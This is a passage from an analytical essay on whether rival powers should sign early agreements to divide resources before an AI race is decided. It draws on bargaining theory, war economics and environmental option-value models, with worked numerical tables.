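The powers lose almost nothing by waiting through modest news, and even a little moral learning or a better-drafted treaty might make up for the loss. But if they wait through news that settles the race, they lose nearly all the gains from agreement. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on whether the odds will move in small steps, with time to sign after each one, or in a single jump. The claim that such deals happen early or not at all fits a jump much better than a gradual change.

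### News that destroys insurance

Accurate information can leave everybody worse off. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagined people who own claims to corn, each of which pays out in only one of two possible futures, and who can insure themselves by trading these claims. If an outsider announces which future will occur before they trade, half of the claims become worthless and nobody will buy them. People who dislike risk would therefore pay the outsider to keep quiet. If they have already traded, the announcement does them no harm.

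At even odds, each of the two powers can guarantee itself 5,000 units by signing now. If they will learn who wins before they can sign, each faces a gamble worth only 100 units. Each would therefore give up as much as 4,900 units to sign before the winner is announced.

Hirshleifer's result changes when people can use the news to produce something different. Knowing which future is coming lets them invest in what will pay off in it, and this gain may outweigh the lost insurance. *The Two Faces of Information* models both effects. Public information helps people prepare for shocks on their own but stops them from sharing the risk. The paper derives conditions under which even free and precise information does more harm than good.

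For a division agreement, the two effects come largely from different kinds of news. News about who will win mostly changes how much each party can demand, while news about what is right can improve the future by changing what the parties do with the resources. Counting all learning as a benefit of waiting would confuse the two.

In the two-view example, suppose that the undecided woman can no longer impose a division and can only help the supporters of views A and B negotiate one. Each camp values resources for its own view by their square root, and a camp that loses the fight gets nothing. If the leading camp wins with probability p, its certainty equivalent is p² of the total and the trailing camp's is (1 − p)², which leaves a surplus of 2p(1 − p). With these values, splitting the surplus equally gives the leader p² + p(1 − p) = p, so each camp's share equals its chance of winning, as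 Tomasik recommends.

At even odds, the camps would divide everything equally, which is worth 0.71 to her. The table shows what she can expect if they wait instead, given that either camp may take the lead. The last two columns also assume that reflection finds the true view with probability 0.3.

| Odds when they sign | No moral learning | Both camps always accept the finding | Both camps accept it half the time |
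|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 80/20 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 90/10 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 99/1 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Certainty (no deal) | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

If both camps would always accept a moral finding, she should prefer to wait unless the odds will become more lopsided than about 97 to 3. If they would accept it only half the time, the limit is about 85 to 15. Half the time seems more realistic, but it may still be too optimistic. A camp that is about to win has little reason to give everything up because of an argument, so learning which camp is likely to win probably also makes a moral finding less valuable.

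The parties may find it hard to learn more about morality without also learning who is likely to win. A philosophical debate reveals nothing about military strength, but if the moral progress comes from more capable AI advisers, the parties will also find out who has the best advisers.

Learning how rich the world will be can end other deals. Moorhouse gives the example of Annie, who doesn't mind risk, and Bob, who has the same logarithmic values as the two powers. Each will own 100 units if the world becomes rich and 10 if it does not, with equal chance. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units in the rich world, and she agrees to pay him 8 in the poor one. Annie's expected holding rises from 55 units to 66, and Bob's certainty equivalent rises from 31.6 to 35.5. Once they know which world they live in, one of them would refuse the deal. So although uncertainty about total wealth gives no reason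 to delay a division into fixed shares, it gives people who want to trade this risk a reason to agree early.

### How much depends on attitudes to risk

With logarithmic utility, losing is far worse than getting half and winning is only slightly better, so the gains from a deal are large. Other assumptions give much smaller gains.

| How each power values resources | Surplus at even odds | Surplus at 90/10 | Leader accepts an equal division up to |
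|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm, loser keeps 1 unit | 98% | 60% | 92% |
| Logarithm, loser keeps 100 units | 80% | 35% | 85% |
| Square root, loser keeps 1 unit | 49% | 18% | 70% |
| Straight line | none | none | 50% |

If the powers value resources linearly, agreement produces no surplus at any odds, so they would have no reason to sign, now or later. The result also depends on how badly the loser fares. A power that expected to keep its territory and a modest income after losing the race would need insurance much less.

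Both parties can gain from an agreement even if only one of them dislikes risk. If the United States valued resources linearly and China valued them logarithmically, then at even odds the United States would demand about half of the resources, China would settle for 1%, and 49% would be left over. China would in effect be buying insurance from the United States, and would probably give up a lot for it.

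Some parties might even prefer the gamble. Tomasik describes an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of the available matter would give this agent a quarter of the maximum value, while an even chance of getting all the matter would give it half the maximum on average. He thinks such agents are rare. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that two states that like gambling could still do better than a war by drawing lots with the same odds and avoiding the losses from fighting. But the loser of the draw might then fight anyway.

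Moorhouse's model leaves out that cost, and including it weakens the claim that the gains disappear. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, considers two states that are dividing $100. Either can start a war that would cost each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning. If neither minds risk, war is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any peaceful split between $31/$69 and $69/$31. If one state is instead certain to win, war is worth $80 to it, and it would still accept a peaceful split that left its rival nearly $20. The gain from avoiding a war does not depend on uncertainty, so it remains after everyone knows who would win, although the rival gets less of the total.

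The gain from avoiding a destructive takeover may be small in the case that worries people most. If a decisive strategic advantage lets the leader take control quickly and with little damage, a late deal would prevent almost no damage, and the main gain from agreement is insurance against losing. If a takeover would be slow and destructive, a late deal remains possible on terms that favour the leader.

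### When both sides expect to win

Moorhouse assumes that the powers agree on the odds. Real rivals often disagree, and overconfidence can prevent a deal that both would otherwise want. If each power puts its own chance of winning at 70%, each demands at least 631 units, leaving 87% of the total. If each puts its chance at 90%, each demands at least 3,981 units, leaving 20%. At 95%, each demands at least 6,310 units, so their combined demands exceed the total and no deal is possible.

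If the powers have logarithmic values, as this model assumes, a deal becomes impossible once each side puts its chance of winning above about 92%, so only extreme overconfidence prevents agreement. With square-root values, the limit falls to about 70%. With linear values and no cost of fighting, any overconfidence prevents agreement.

Studies of lawsuits use the same reasoning. In *Bargaining with Optimism*, Yildiz (2010) explains that two risk-neutral parties will fail to settle when the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of it by more than their combined legal costs divided by the sum at stake. With $1 million at stake and $200,000 in combined costs, they go to court if the plaintiff's estimate is more than 20 percentage points higher. Princeton University spent more than $40 million on its legal defence before it settled with the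 Robertson family in 2008.

Overconfident rivals may agree without delay when they can sign at any of many dates. Yildiz, in *Bargaining without a Common Prior*, proves that two optimists will agree immediately if both will remain optimistic for long enough. When both sides will still demand a lot next year, only a narrow range of deals will be possible then, so having the upper hand next year is worth little and neither side gains much by waiting for it.

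Bargainers delay because they expect the other side to learn. In Yildiz's *Waiting to Persuade*, two people bargain over a dollar that loses value with each period of delay, and the person who makes each offer is chosen at random. Each believes the draws will favour them more often than the other person thinks, and both revise their beliefs as they watch. Each expects the evidence to persuade the other to give in soon, so both wait. They settle when further draws no longer change their beliefs much, long before they agree about the odds, and they could have calculated that date at the start. Yildiz puts the possible loss at about 17% of what they have to divide.

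A deadline can cause even greater losses. If both sides would lose everything by failing to agree by a certain date, the side with more bargaining power on that date can demand a lot, and each optimist expects to be that side. They may then wait until the last moment and lose about half of the value. *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2014) finds a similar delay before elections.

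Two governments that each expect the next generation of AI to confirm their lead seem likely to behave this way. They are worse off than Yildiz's bargainers, who still find a deal worth making after they have learned. By the time the evidence persuades the trailing government to lower its demands, the leader may no longer want to share.

But news can also make a deal possible. Suppose each power puts its own chance at 95%, so no deal is possible. If both then conclude from a public test that the United States has an 80% chance, a surplus of 84% appears, but if they conclude that the chance is 99%, the surplus is only 9%. Hirshleifer's advice to trade before the news arrives is right for parties who agree about the odds, but badly overconfident rivals may need some news before they can agree, as long as it doesn't settle the contest.

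Hirshleifer noticed that people who disagree are often eager to have the facts revealed. In his example, a horse race costs $100 to run, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. If several owners each expect to win $90 by betting on their own horse, they will pay for the race together. Rivals in a technological race may likewise compete partly because each is sure it will win.

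Fearon explains why governments often can't correct their estimates by comparing evidence. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew much more than Russia about the quality of both armies, and Russia refused to compromise because it thought Japan too weak to fight. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced its strength, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. A state that revealed its best AI system to prove its strength would run a similar risk.

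Fearon also reports that he knows of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis lowered their estimate of their own chances because the other side stood firm. This is a reason to doubt that real governments would follow a shared estimate of p as it changes. They might ignore a long series of warnings, then change their minds suddenly when it is too late to bargain.

### Promises that the rising side would not keep

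A deal can also fail when everybody agrees about the odds, because the odds are about to change. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a rising state would like to promise its declining rival a generous share of future benefits, but the rival knows that the rising state will want to renegotiate once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore fight now, even if it does not expect anyone to attack it later, because it fears the peace it would have to accept. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders were willing to risk a general war partly because Russia's army was growing.

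Powell turns this into a general condition. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the difference between everything there is to divide and what the two sides could secure by fighting. If fighting destroys a fraction d of the value, patient states that don't mind risk will fight when the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by more than d/(1 − d):

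- If fighting would destroy 10% of the value, a rise of more than 11 percentage points is enough to cause a war.
- If it would destroy 20%, the rise must be more than 25 points.
- A rise from even odds to certain victory is 50 points, so it leads to war unless fighting would destroy at least a third of everything.

The size of each shift in power also matters. If the same total shift is spread over many periods, each step may be smaller than the surplus, and the declining state can accept slightly worse terms each time without ever preferring to fight. A sudden breakthrough in AI would therefore be far more dangerous than steady progress to the same point.

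Powell's condition suggests that signing early is not enough, because the eventual leader will want to break an agreement made at even odds. The parties can get the large surplus in Moorhouse's model only if something other than their own interests holds them to the terms. Fearon mentions one partial remedy, in which the rising state gives away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers did this when they let their rivals take compensating territory. Giving rivals access to computing hardware might serve the same purpose between AI powers, although hardware is probably easier to take back than territory.

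*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's analysis to states that are competing to build superintelligence. It concludes that hidden information and the inability to make binding promises both add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state succeeds, and that the second problem is more serious. If so, a trailing state that can't get a credible promise of a share may try to stop the race by force, which would be worse for both states than either a deal or an uncontested win.

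Leaders may also reject a deal that would be good for their country. In another of Powell's models, the faction in power is more likely to keep office after winning a war than after a compromise. Suppose each side is equally likely to win, war destroys a fifth of the value, and the faction out of office gets a tenth of whatever its country has. A government with a 50% chance of keeping office after a compromise and a 90% chance after a victory would demand at least 66% of the total. The rival state would give up at most 60%, so the two would not agree on a deal, even though both countries would gain from one. Company executives who would lose their position under an agreement to share might make the same calculation.

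### Agreeing before anyone knows their position

Moorhouse also gives a fairness reason to prefer early deals. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi asked what social arrangements people would choose if they did not know what their place in society would be. He showed that if they maximise their expected utility, they will choose the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of everyone's utility. John Rawls later used a similar "veil of ignorance", but argued that people behind it would protect whoever ends up worst off.

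Rival powers that don't know who will win are behind a partial veil of ignorance. Each has a selfish reason to make the loser's share generous, because it might be the loser. Once the result is known, the terms depend on what each side could do without a deal, and the weaker side gets little. Forethought suggests in its summary that the start of an intelligence explosion may be the last time people share so much ignorance about such long-lasting outcomes.

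Moorhouse admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the parties know a good deal about their positions, and philosophers dispute whether Harsanyi's result supports adding up the welfare of different people. How much the veil hides also depends on the parties' values. When the leader has an 80% chance of winning, splitting the surplus equally gives the leader 58% of the resources if both powers have logarithmic values and about 80% if they have square-root values.

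A more serious limit is that the veil protects only those who might win. In Moorhouse's model, a country with a 1% chance of gaining a decisive advantage would accept about one unit out of 10,000 in place of the gamble. Countries with no chance, and animals or digital minds that can't compete, have no leverage before or after the result is known, so an early deal will treat them well only if one of the powers cares about them.

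A party's chance of winning also need not be related to its chance of being right. This hardly matters to the undecided woman while her credence in view A is 60%, because an equal division is then almost as good as the best one. If her credence in A were 90%, the equal division would be worth 0.71 and the best division 0.91. If the camps were equally likely to win, they would then reach an agreement that is fair to both but that she would think gives far too much to a view that is probably false.

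## The cost of a bad division and the cost of a missed one

An agreement that both parties accept can still give too much to a false view, and it may bind everyone forever. If the parties don't sign because they fear that mistake, one of them may take everything, which could be just as permanent. Environmental economists study a similar dilemma, in which acting and failing to act both have irreversible effects.

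### Sunk costs and sunk benefits

In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility, one that favors waiting and one that favors acting now. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless. A cost-benefit analysis that ignores this will lead to acting too soon. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, and an acidified lake may never recover. Preventing such lasting damage is a "sunk benefit" of acting now, and an analysis that ignores it will lead to acting too late.

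In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) gives an example in which society can pay $2 billion to end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton does $20 of damage for every year it stays in the environment. In ten years, people will learn whether the figure from then on is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. The pollutant decays by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. Acting today has a net present value of $0.5 billion, so under the usual rule society should act.

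If society waits, it will pay for the policy only if the damage turns out to be $30. It postpones the $2 billion and has an even chance of never spending it, which saves $1.33 billion on average in today's money. The extra pollution costs $1.24 billion, so waiting is slightly better. Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer:

| Assumptions | Saving from waiting ($ billion) | Extra damage from waiting ($ billion) | Better course |
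|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.33 | 1.24 | Wait |
| Pollutant decays by only 1% a year | 1.33 | 1.49 | Act now |
| Society can recover 90% of the cost by cancelling the policy | 0.73 | 0.82 | Act now |
| Damage will be $0 or $40, not $10 or $30 | 1.33 | 0.82 | Wait |

Slower decay makes the damage more permanent, and a refund makes the policy less permanent. Either is enough to make acting now better.

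A wider range of possible damage favours waiting, even though the average is still $20. If the damage turns out to be high, society would want the policy whether or not it had waited. The only reason to wait is that the damage may turn out to be low, in which case society would regret having spent the money. Likewise, in the two-view example, the only reason to wait is the chance that reflection succeeds and the decision-maker would have regretted signing.

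For a division agreement, signing corresponds to the costly policy, and a takeover by one party corresponds to the permanent damage.

### Which irreversibility prevails

In Pindyck's 1998 models, more uncertainty always means more delay. When the damage per ton has a volatility of 20% a year, society should wait until the damage reaches $32 per ton, twice the $16 at which it would act under certainty. This 100% irreversibility premium is the same as the one McDonald and Siegel's formula gave. Adopting the policy commits society to lower emissions forever, at a large cost, while waiting another month adds only a month's emissions.

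Most of the early climate studies reviewed in Pindyck's *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (2006) found that the sunk cost of equipment mattered more than the persistence of emissions. Kolstad ran a climate model over 20 ten-year periods and found that only the sunk cost mattered, because temperatures rise so slowly that society could always correct a mistake by cutting emissions slightly later. Fisher and Narain also found that the sunk cost had a much larger effect. A simpler two-period model by Kolstad gave no general answer, since the balance depends partly on whether the gas decays faster than the equipment wears out.

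Models with a possible catastrophe give different results. In one by Clarke and Reed, a disaster that permanently reduces welfare to zero can strike at any time. Society should pollute less now if the probability of disaster rises steeply with the amount of pollution, but more if the probability doesn't depend on pollution, because restraint would not make the disaster less likely.

A missed division is more like this kind of catastrophe than like the slow build-up of a gas, because somebody might gain a decisive lead during one more month of waiting. Clarke and Reed's result also suggests that hurrying is justified only if an early agreement makes a takeover less likely or limits what the winner can take.

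Pindyck warned that modelers more or less assume the disasters in their catastrophe models instead of inferring them from evidence, and concluded that research had not settled whether to cut emissions quickly or slowly. The same warning applies to a decisive strategic advantage, since no state has ever gained one over the whole world.

In *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, Pommeret and Prieur (2009) argue that earlier studies favoured delay partly because permanent damage could hardly affect their results. In Pommeret and Prieur's model, a government can pay once to bring pollution down to the level it wants. It can pollute more beforehand if this clean-up is cheap, but should pollute less from the start if it is expensive. The two irreversibilities cancel out when the clean-up costs about $10 per ton of carbon dioxide. At $27.28, a cost they take from a standard climate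 model, a government that ignores both irreversibilities pollutes too much.

In this model, greater uncertainty means the government should pollute less in the meantime and wait for stronger reasons before paying for the clean-up. Rival powers could follow a similar policy by putting off a permanent division while taking unusual care that nobody pulls ahead. The model's numbers are only illustrative. The version published later, *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* (2013), models a different policy, which speeds up the natural absorption of pollution.

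Other results depend on how the uncertainty behaves. Saphores (2002), in *Environmental Uncertainty and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that Pindyck's model of a fluctuating pollutant allows pollution to fall below zero. In one very uncertain case, ruling this out lowers the threshold for action from 25.75 million tons to 18.5 million. If pollution also fluctuates more widely as it accumulates, enough uncertainty makes it best to act immediately. An undated abstract, *On the Role of Uncertainty in Timing Environmental Policies*, reports that greater volatility hastens action when the amount of pollution and the harm it does tend to rise together, and delays it when one tends to rise as the other falls.

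The stakes of an AI race and the chance that somebody wins it outright probably rise together, since both depend on how capable the systems become. This is some reason to expect uncertainty to favour committing early over waiting. But none of these models includes a rival who gains from the other side's delay, so they are a rough guide at best.

Sims and Finnoff (2016), in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, accept that the economic irreversibility often has the larger effect, and revisit that result for an invasive species that may pass a point of no return. They suggest that environmental debates persist partly because people disagree about how irreversible each step is. Disagreements about dividing future resources may persist for the same reason.

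### Why a bad division would be hard to correct

The most obvious danger is that the parties lock in shares based on a moral mistake. Suppose the decision-maker in the two-view example signs the 69/31 split, but a wiser person would have given view A a credence of only 10%. By the wiser person's standards, that split is worth 0.58, compared with 0.91 for the best split. Correcting the mistake would require A's supporters to give up most of what they own, and they could refuse. An AI system built to stop either side from cheating might also stop well-meaning people from changing the terms.

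Even this bad division, a 69/31 split, is better than an even fight for everything at every credence. The split is worth 0.55 even if view B is certainly true, while the fight is worth 0.50. Having no agreement could be better if the true view were likely to win the fight. For example, if B were certainly true and its supporters had a 60% chance of winning, having no agreement would be worth 0.60.

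Some parties with a stake in the division may also be absent from the negotiations. In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse's basic case for early deals is that everyone who signs expects to gain and nobody else is hurt. But a treaty in which two powers divide all of space between them hurts anyone else who might later have had a claim. For example, people might come to believe that digital minds deserve resources of their own, but if the treaty has already assigned everything, those minds will depend on gifts from the owners.

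An undecided decision-maker can lose almost nothing by giving a doubtful claim a share. Suppose she gives 10% credence to a third view, C, and keeps her credences in A and B in their old proportions. If C gets nothing, the best split is worth 0.65, as it was when she reserved 10% for an unknown view. If C gets a tenth of the resources, the best split of the rest is still worth 0.65, and C's share would achieve 0.32 if C were true. The powers negotiating a real treaty are less likely to be undecided, and each would see a share for C as a loss.

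People can also sell a claim before they understand what it is worth. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. According to Forethought's essay, most people were struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. Something similar could happen with claims to stars or sunlight, because the rich and well connected may be the first to realise their value. Recovering would be even harder if AI had replaced most human work, since people could not earn the wealth back.

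Moorhouse separates this from the ordinary regret of losing a bet. A homeowner whose house never burns down gets nothing back from fire insurance, but buying it was still sensible. Someone who sold a claim to a galaxy because they could not imagine a use for it might later see that they had reasoned badly from the facts they had at the time. For similar reasons, societies forbid children to take on debt or get tattoos. In a comment on Forethought's summary, Owen Cotton-Barratt doubts that the essay covers more than a small part of the possible deals, and guesses that truly wise ones would look quite different from any Moorhouse describes.

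The Russian case is a weaker warning for rival powers than for individuals. The voucher holders already owned something and would have kept it by doing nothing, while a power that does nothing may lose everything. Individuals who can expect a secure share of future wealth therefore have much less reason to trade early than states in a race.

### Why a missed division would be hard to correct

Once one party controls nearly everything, rivals have nothing to offer it and no way to threaten it, so they can get a share only if it chooses to give them one. Forethought's essay adds that a single autocrat could impose narrow values on everyone and leave them nowhere else to go.

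A bad division leaves more ways to recover than a missed one. Each group can still change how it uses its own share and trade with the others. With two separate systems, people could also compare how each turned out. These are the main reasons to think dividing resources among several groups preserves later options even though the shares are fixed.

In the two-view example, suppose there is a 0.3 chance that people will discover the true view, whether or not they have signed. If they discover it before signing, everyone accepts it, as before. If they discover it afterwards, supporters of the false view change how they use their share half the time. Committing now is then worth 0.76 instead of 0.72, and the break-even hazard falls from 27% to 14%. If a lone winner were just as willing to change, a missed division would also lose less value, and the break-even hazard would be 18%.

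Signing early therefore sacrifices moral knowledge only to the extent that people would give up a claim before signing but not afterwards. Some people probably would, since dropping a demand is easier than handing over property. But a group that rejects an argument while bargaining would probably also reject it as an owner.

### Several powers, or one

In a comment on Forethought's summary, OscarD doubts that several independent powers would keep the future open, worrying that rivals who spread into space together would bring war, threats and wasteful competition. They might, for example, burn through resources simply to get ahead of each other.

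In the two-view example, a division is worth 0.72 and a takeover 0.50, so conflict would have to destroy about 31% of the division's value to make the two equal. A smaller loss can still affect the timing. If conflict would destroy 10% of the value of any division, but would not occur among people who had agreed on the true view, the break-even hazard rises from 27% to 41%.

Threats could do more harm than waste would. One power might threaten to create something its rival finds horrifying, and carry out the threat if the rival refused to give in. Suppose such an outcome is worth −1, as bad as the best outcome is good, and could not happen under a single winner. A 13% chance of it would then cancel the advantage of dividing. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance. But a lone ruler could also do terrible things without any threat, and a struggle to become one could be very destructive.

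OscarD would prefer the United States and China to build one superintelligence together and give each country's values some weight in it. A single system could arrange moral trades more easily than two powers that distrust each other. In a more ambitious version, the two countries agree on a process of moral education, using both Western and Chinese texts, and let the system act on its conclusions. OscarD thinks both countries might accept this because each sincerely believes that a fair process would vindicate its own values.

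That may ask too much of parties who dislike risk. If the process gives everything to whichever side it vindicates, the limits are the same as for a leader deciding whether to accept an equal split. With logarithmic values, each power would prefer the process to an equal split only if it were more than about 92% sure of being vindicated. With square-root values, the threshold is about 70%. Two powers could both be that confident, but at least one would be badly wrong, and its successors might then try to stop the system from acting on its conclusions.

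In other comments, Will Aldred suggested that a joint system would give humanity a united front if it ever met an alien civilisation, and Michael Dickens argued that two countries willing to cooperate this closely should first agree not to build superintelligence until there is a broad consensus on how to do it safely.

OscarD's worry is mainly an objection to dividing the future into separate camps. It is a weaker reason to delay an agreement, because the parties would also have to agree on a joint system before one of them won.

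### Why an agreement might not hold

An agreement to divide resources can have permanent terms and still fail within a year. States can't appeal to a higher authority to enforce a treaty. They usually keep their promises partly because they fear sanctions or a bad reputation. Forethought's essay points out that those penalties would not matter to a power that could gain control of everything by breaking its word.

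Moorhouse considers several replacements. The parties could grow at the same rate, with each ready to retaliate if the other grew too fast. This works only if each can see what the other has, no single act of cheating would be decisive, and both care enough about the future. Similarly, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, which kept both sides vulnerable and made a first strike less tempting. AI powers could likewise preserve a way to disable each other's systems. The weak point is that a state might build the decisive technology in secret.

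Each power could also bind itself by giving an AI system the authority to retaliate against cheating, or even to damage the power's own country if its leaders broke the agreement. But the other side would have to be sure that the system worked that way. Alternatively, the powers could jointly build an AI-controlled military force strong enough to stop either of them. Humans have never made such an arrangement work, because whoever captured the force would control everything. Moorhouse suggests that an AI force might be harder to corrupt if both sides had designed it and could inspect its goals.

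A more familiar way to hold a deal together is for the parties to become dependent on each other. The early members of the European Union gradually merged their trade policy and competition rules, partly to make war between them unthinkable. Goldstein and Salib proposed in 2025 that rival powers develop frontier AI jointly. Moorhouse is unsure whether these methods would be enough to hold a great-power deal together, but is more hopeful than not. Moorhouse adds that leaders may reject the most promising methods as too strange and untested.

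Private parties can go to court, but the law may not support the contracts they want. Much depends on how people come to own the new resources:

- If governments auction them, two people can place money in escrow today, and the winner of the deal can use it to bid. Radio spectrum is a precedent. People treated the idea of auctioning it as a joke when someone first seriously proposed it, but the first American auction raised more than $600 million.
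- If governments hand them out, for example as "star credits" for every citizen, most of a person's wealth may arrive after the deal. She would have to promise income that she does not yet have. In most common-law countries, people generally can't sign away income from a contract that does not exist yet, and the law often restricts the sale even of guaranteed future income.
- If nobody can sell them, people could trade only political influence. Most democracies forbid the sale of votes, although Americans may effectively swap them.

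The scale of the change is another problem for treaties and contracts. Suppose a shopkeeper rents a neon sign for several years, and then a war brings a ban on lights at night. The shopkeeper could have added a clause about blackouts, but only by foreseeing them. People who make agreements before advanced AI may not even be able to list the possible outcomes, let alone say what should happen in each. Some outcomes may also be so unfamiliar that the agreement's words no longer fit them. For example, a treaty that gives each citizen an equal share is hard to apply once a citizen can be copied a million times.

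The law makes this harder, because contract and treaty law can both release parties from their duties when circumstances change dramatically. A party that wanted to escape the agreement could argue that the arrival of advanced AI was such a change, even though the agreement was made to deal with it. Vaguer terms might be easier to adapt to surprises, but a dominant party could interpret them in its own favour.

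### How durability changes the break-even hazard

Many of these problems are worse for agreements made early. Methods for checking what an AI system will do may improve, and people will have a better idea of what they are dividing. If reflection succeeds with probability 0.3, a lasting agreement made now is worth 0.22 more than no deal, and waiting is worth 0.30 more if the window stays open. Let a be the chance that an early agreement holds, and b the chance that a later one does. If a broken agreement leaves the parties with the no-deal future, the break-even hazard is

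h = 1 − (a × 0.22)/(b × 0.30).

| Early agreement holds | Later agreement holds | Break-even hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 27% |
| 80% | 100% | 42% |
| 50% | 100% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 27% |
| 50% | 40% | 9% |
| 80% | 50% | none: commit at any hazard |

If an early agreement has an even chance of failing and a later one is certain to hold, the decision-maker should wait unless the window is more likely than not to close. But if both have an even chance of failing, the break-even hazard is still 27%. Doubt about treaties in general is therefore no reason to wait, because it makes every agreement less valuable, and only a difference in durability affects the timing.

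This difference could favour either earlier or later agreements. Better verification favours later ones. So does Powell's argument about shifts in power, since an agreement signed at even odds has to survive one side pulling ahead, while a later one can reflect an existing lead. But mutual dependence takes years to develop, and powers that start merging their institutions while they are equal may find it harder to separate. One side may also be too strong for anyone to punish by the time the verification technology is ready.

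The break-even hazard also depends on how an early agreement fails. It is 64% if failure leaves the parties with no deal at all. If the agreement instead breaks down quickly, over a disputed inspection for example, and the parties end up exactly where they would have been if they had waited, they lose only the effort of negotiating. The break-even hazard then returns to 27%, however often early agreements fail.

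An agreement's failure is dangerous when nobody notices it until a cheating party has won. A state that relaxed its own efforts because it trusted the agreement could then be worse off than if it had never signed. Good monitoring is valuable even when it can't prevent cheating, because it can reveal the cheating while the parties can still bargain.

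## Partial, time-limited and conditional commitments

An agreement to divide future resources can be partial, time-limited or conditional. Rival parties could divide a tenth of the resources and leave the rest open, make an agreement that lasts twenty years, or decide in advance what will happen if people discover which moral view is true. Such agreements provide less protection than a full agreement but preserve some of the benefit of waiting.

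### Guaranteeing part of the total

Suppose the decision-maker in the two-view example gives each view a credence of 50%, which keeps the algebra simple. Today she can guarantee a share s of all resources, split equally between the views. If the window stays open, she learns which view is true and gives it everything that is left. If the window closes, which happens with probability h, the two sides are equally likely to win what is left, but the loser keeps its guaranteed s/2.

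The true view gets 1 − s/2 of the resources if the window stays open or if its own supporters win, which has probability a = 1 − h/2. It gets only s/2 if the wrong side wins, which has probability b = h/2. The expected value is

a√(1 − s/2) + b√(s/2),

which is highest when

s = 2b²/(a² + b²).

| Hazard (h) | Best share to guarantee now | Value of guaranteeing that share | Value of guaranteeing nothing | Value of dividing everything now |
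|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 6% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 60% | 31% | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 62% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

If she had to bind everything or nothing, she would bind nothing at a hazard below 59% and everything above it. A partial guarantee helps most near that threshold. At a hazard of 60%, the two extremes are almost equally good, and guaranteeing 31% is clearly better than either. At a hazard of 30%, the best guarantee adds only about 0.01, so it isn't worth having if negotiating it would lose her more than that.

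Most of the gain from a guarantee comes from the first few percent, because a view with a hundredth of the resources achieves a tenth of what it could with all of them. At a hazard of 60%, guaranteeing 10% is worth 0.75, which captures about four fifths of the gain from guaranteeing 31%. A small guarantee is also less tempting to break than an equal division of everything. After an equal division, a side that could seize the other's half would raise its own value by 0.29, while the winner of a contest after a 31% guarantee would gain only 0.08 by seizing the loser's part.

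The table assumes that she is certain to learn the truth if the window stays open. If reflection instead succeeds with probability 0.3, and she splits the remainder equally when it fails, the best guarantee at a hazard of 30% rises from 6% to 30%. A 30% guarantee is then worth 0.74, compared with 0.71 for guaranteeing either nothing or everything.

A decision-maker who values resources linearly should guarantee nothing unless the window for dividing them later is certain to close. If she guarantees a unit in equal parts, the true view gets half of it. If she leaves the unit open and the window closes, the true view has an even chance of getting all of it, which is worth the same on average. If the window stays open, the true view gets the whole unit. Leaving the unit open is therefore never worse, and a partial guarantee makes sense only if her returns diminish.

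Viscusi (1988), in *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels*, finds that when a policy is irreversible, the best first step is generally smaller than a planner would choose by looking only at the present. However, it may be larger if adding to the policy later has a fixed cost, and it should be at least as large if each unit's benefit rises over time. Both exceptions could apply to a treaty that is expensive to reopen and that protects the parties from a growing danger.

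In *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility* (1985), Viscusi had already found that a planner who may be unable to reduce an investment later should start smaller, and one who may be unable to increase it should start larger. If both are possible, the best initial investment may be smaller or larger. Both apply to a guarantee to rival views, since nobody can take it back or, once the window closes, add to it. Viscusi also found that any chance of being unable to adjust the investment later should affect its initial size. Similarly, in the two-view example, even a 10% hazard justifies a very small guarantee.

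### Caps on what people can sign away

Moorhouse suggests in Forethought's essay that society could limit early deals to, say, 10% of each person's eventual claim on future resources. Someone who made a terrible bargain would still have the other 90%. Society could also cap the fraction of all resources that anyone can own, which might prevent a repeat of the Russian voucher sales.

Rival powers could set a similar limit on a treaty, and they would lose less of its benefit than one might expect. The two powers with logarithmic values, for example, each have an even chance of winning 10,000 units. If they divide only a tenth of this equally and let the winner take the rest, the loser gets 500 units and the winner 9,500. Each power values this gamble as highly as a sure 2,179 units, compared with 100 for the race alone and 5,000 for an equal division of everything. Dividing just 1% would raise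 the figure from 100 to 705.

A leader would also accept a small division in some cases where it would refuse a large one. It would divide everything equally only if its chance of winning were below about 92%, but it would divide a tenth of the resources equally at any chance up to about 99%. With square-root values, the limits are 70% and 89%. Powers that can't agree on a full division, or that wait too long to make one, might therefore still agree on a small one.

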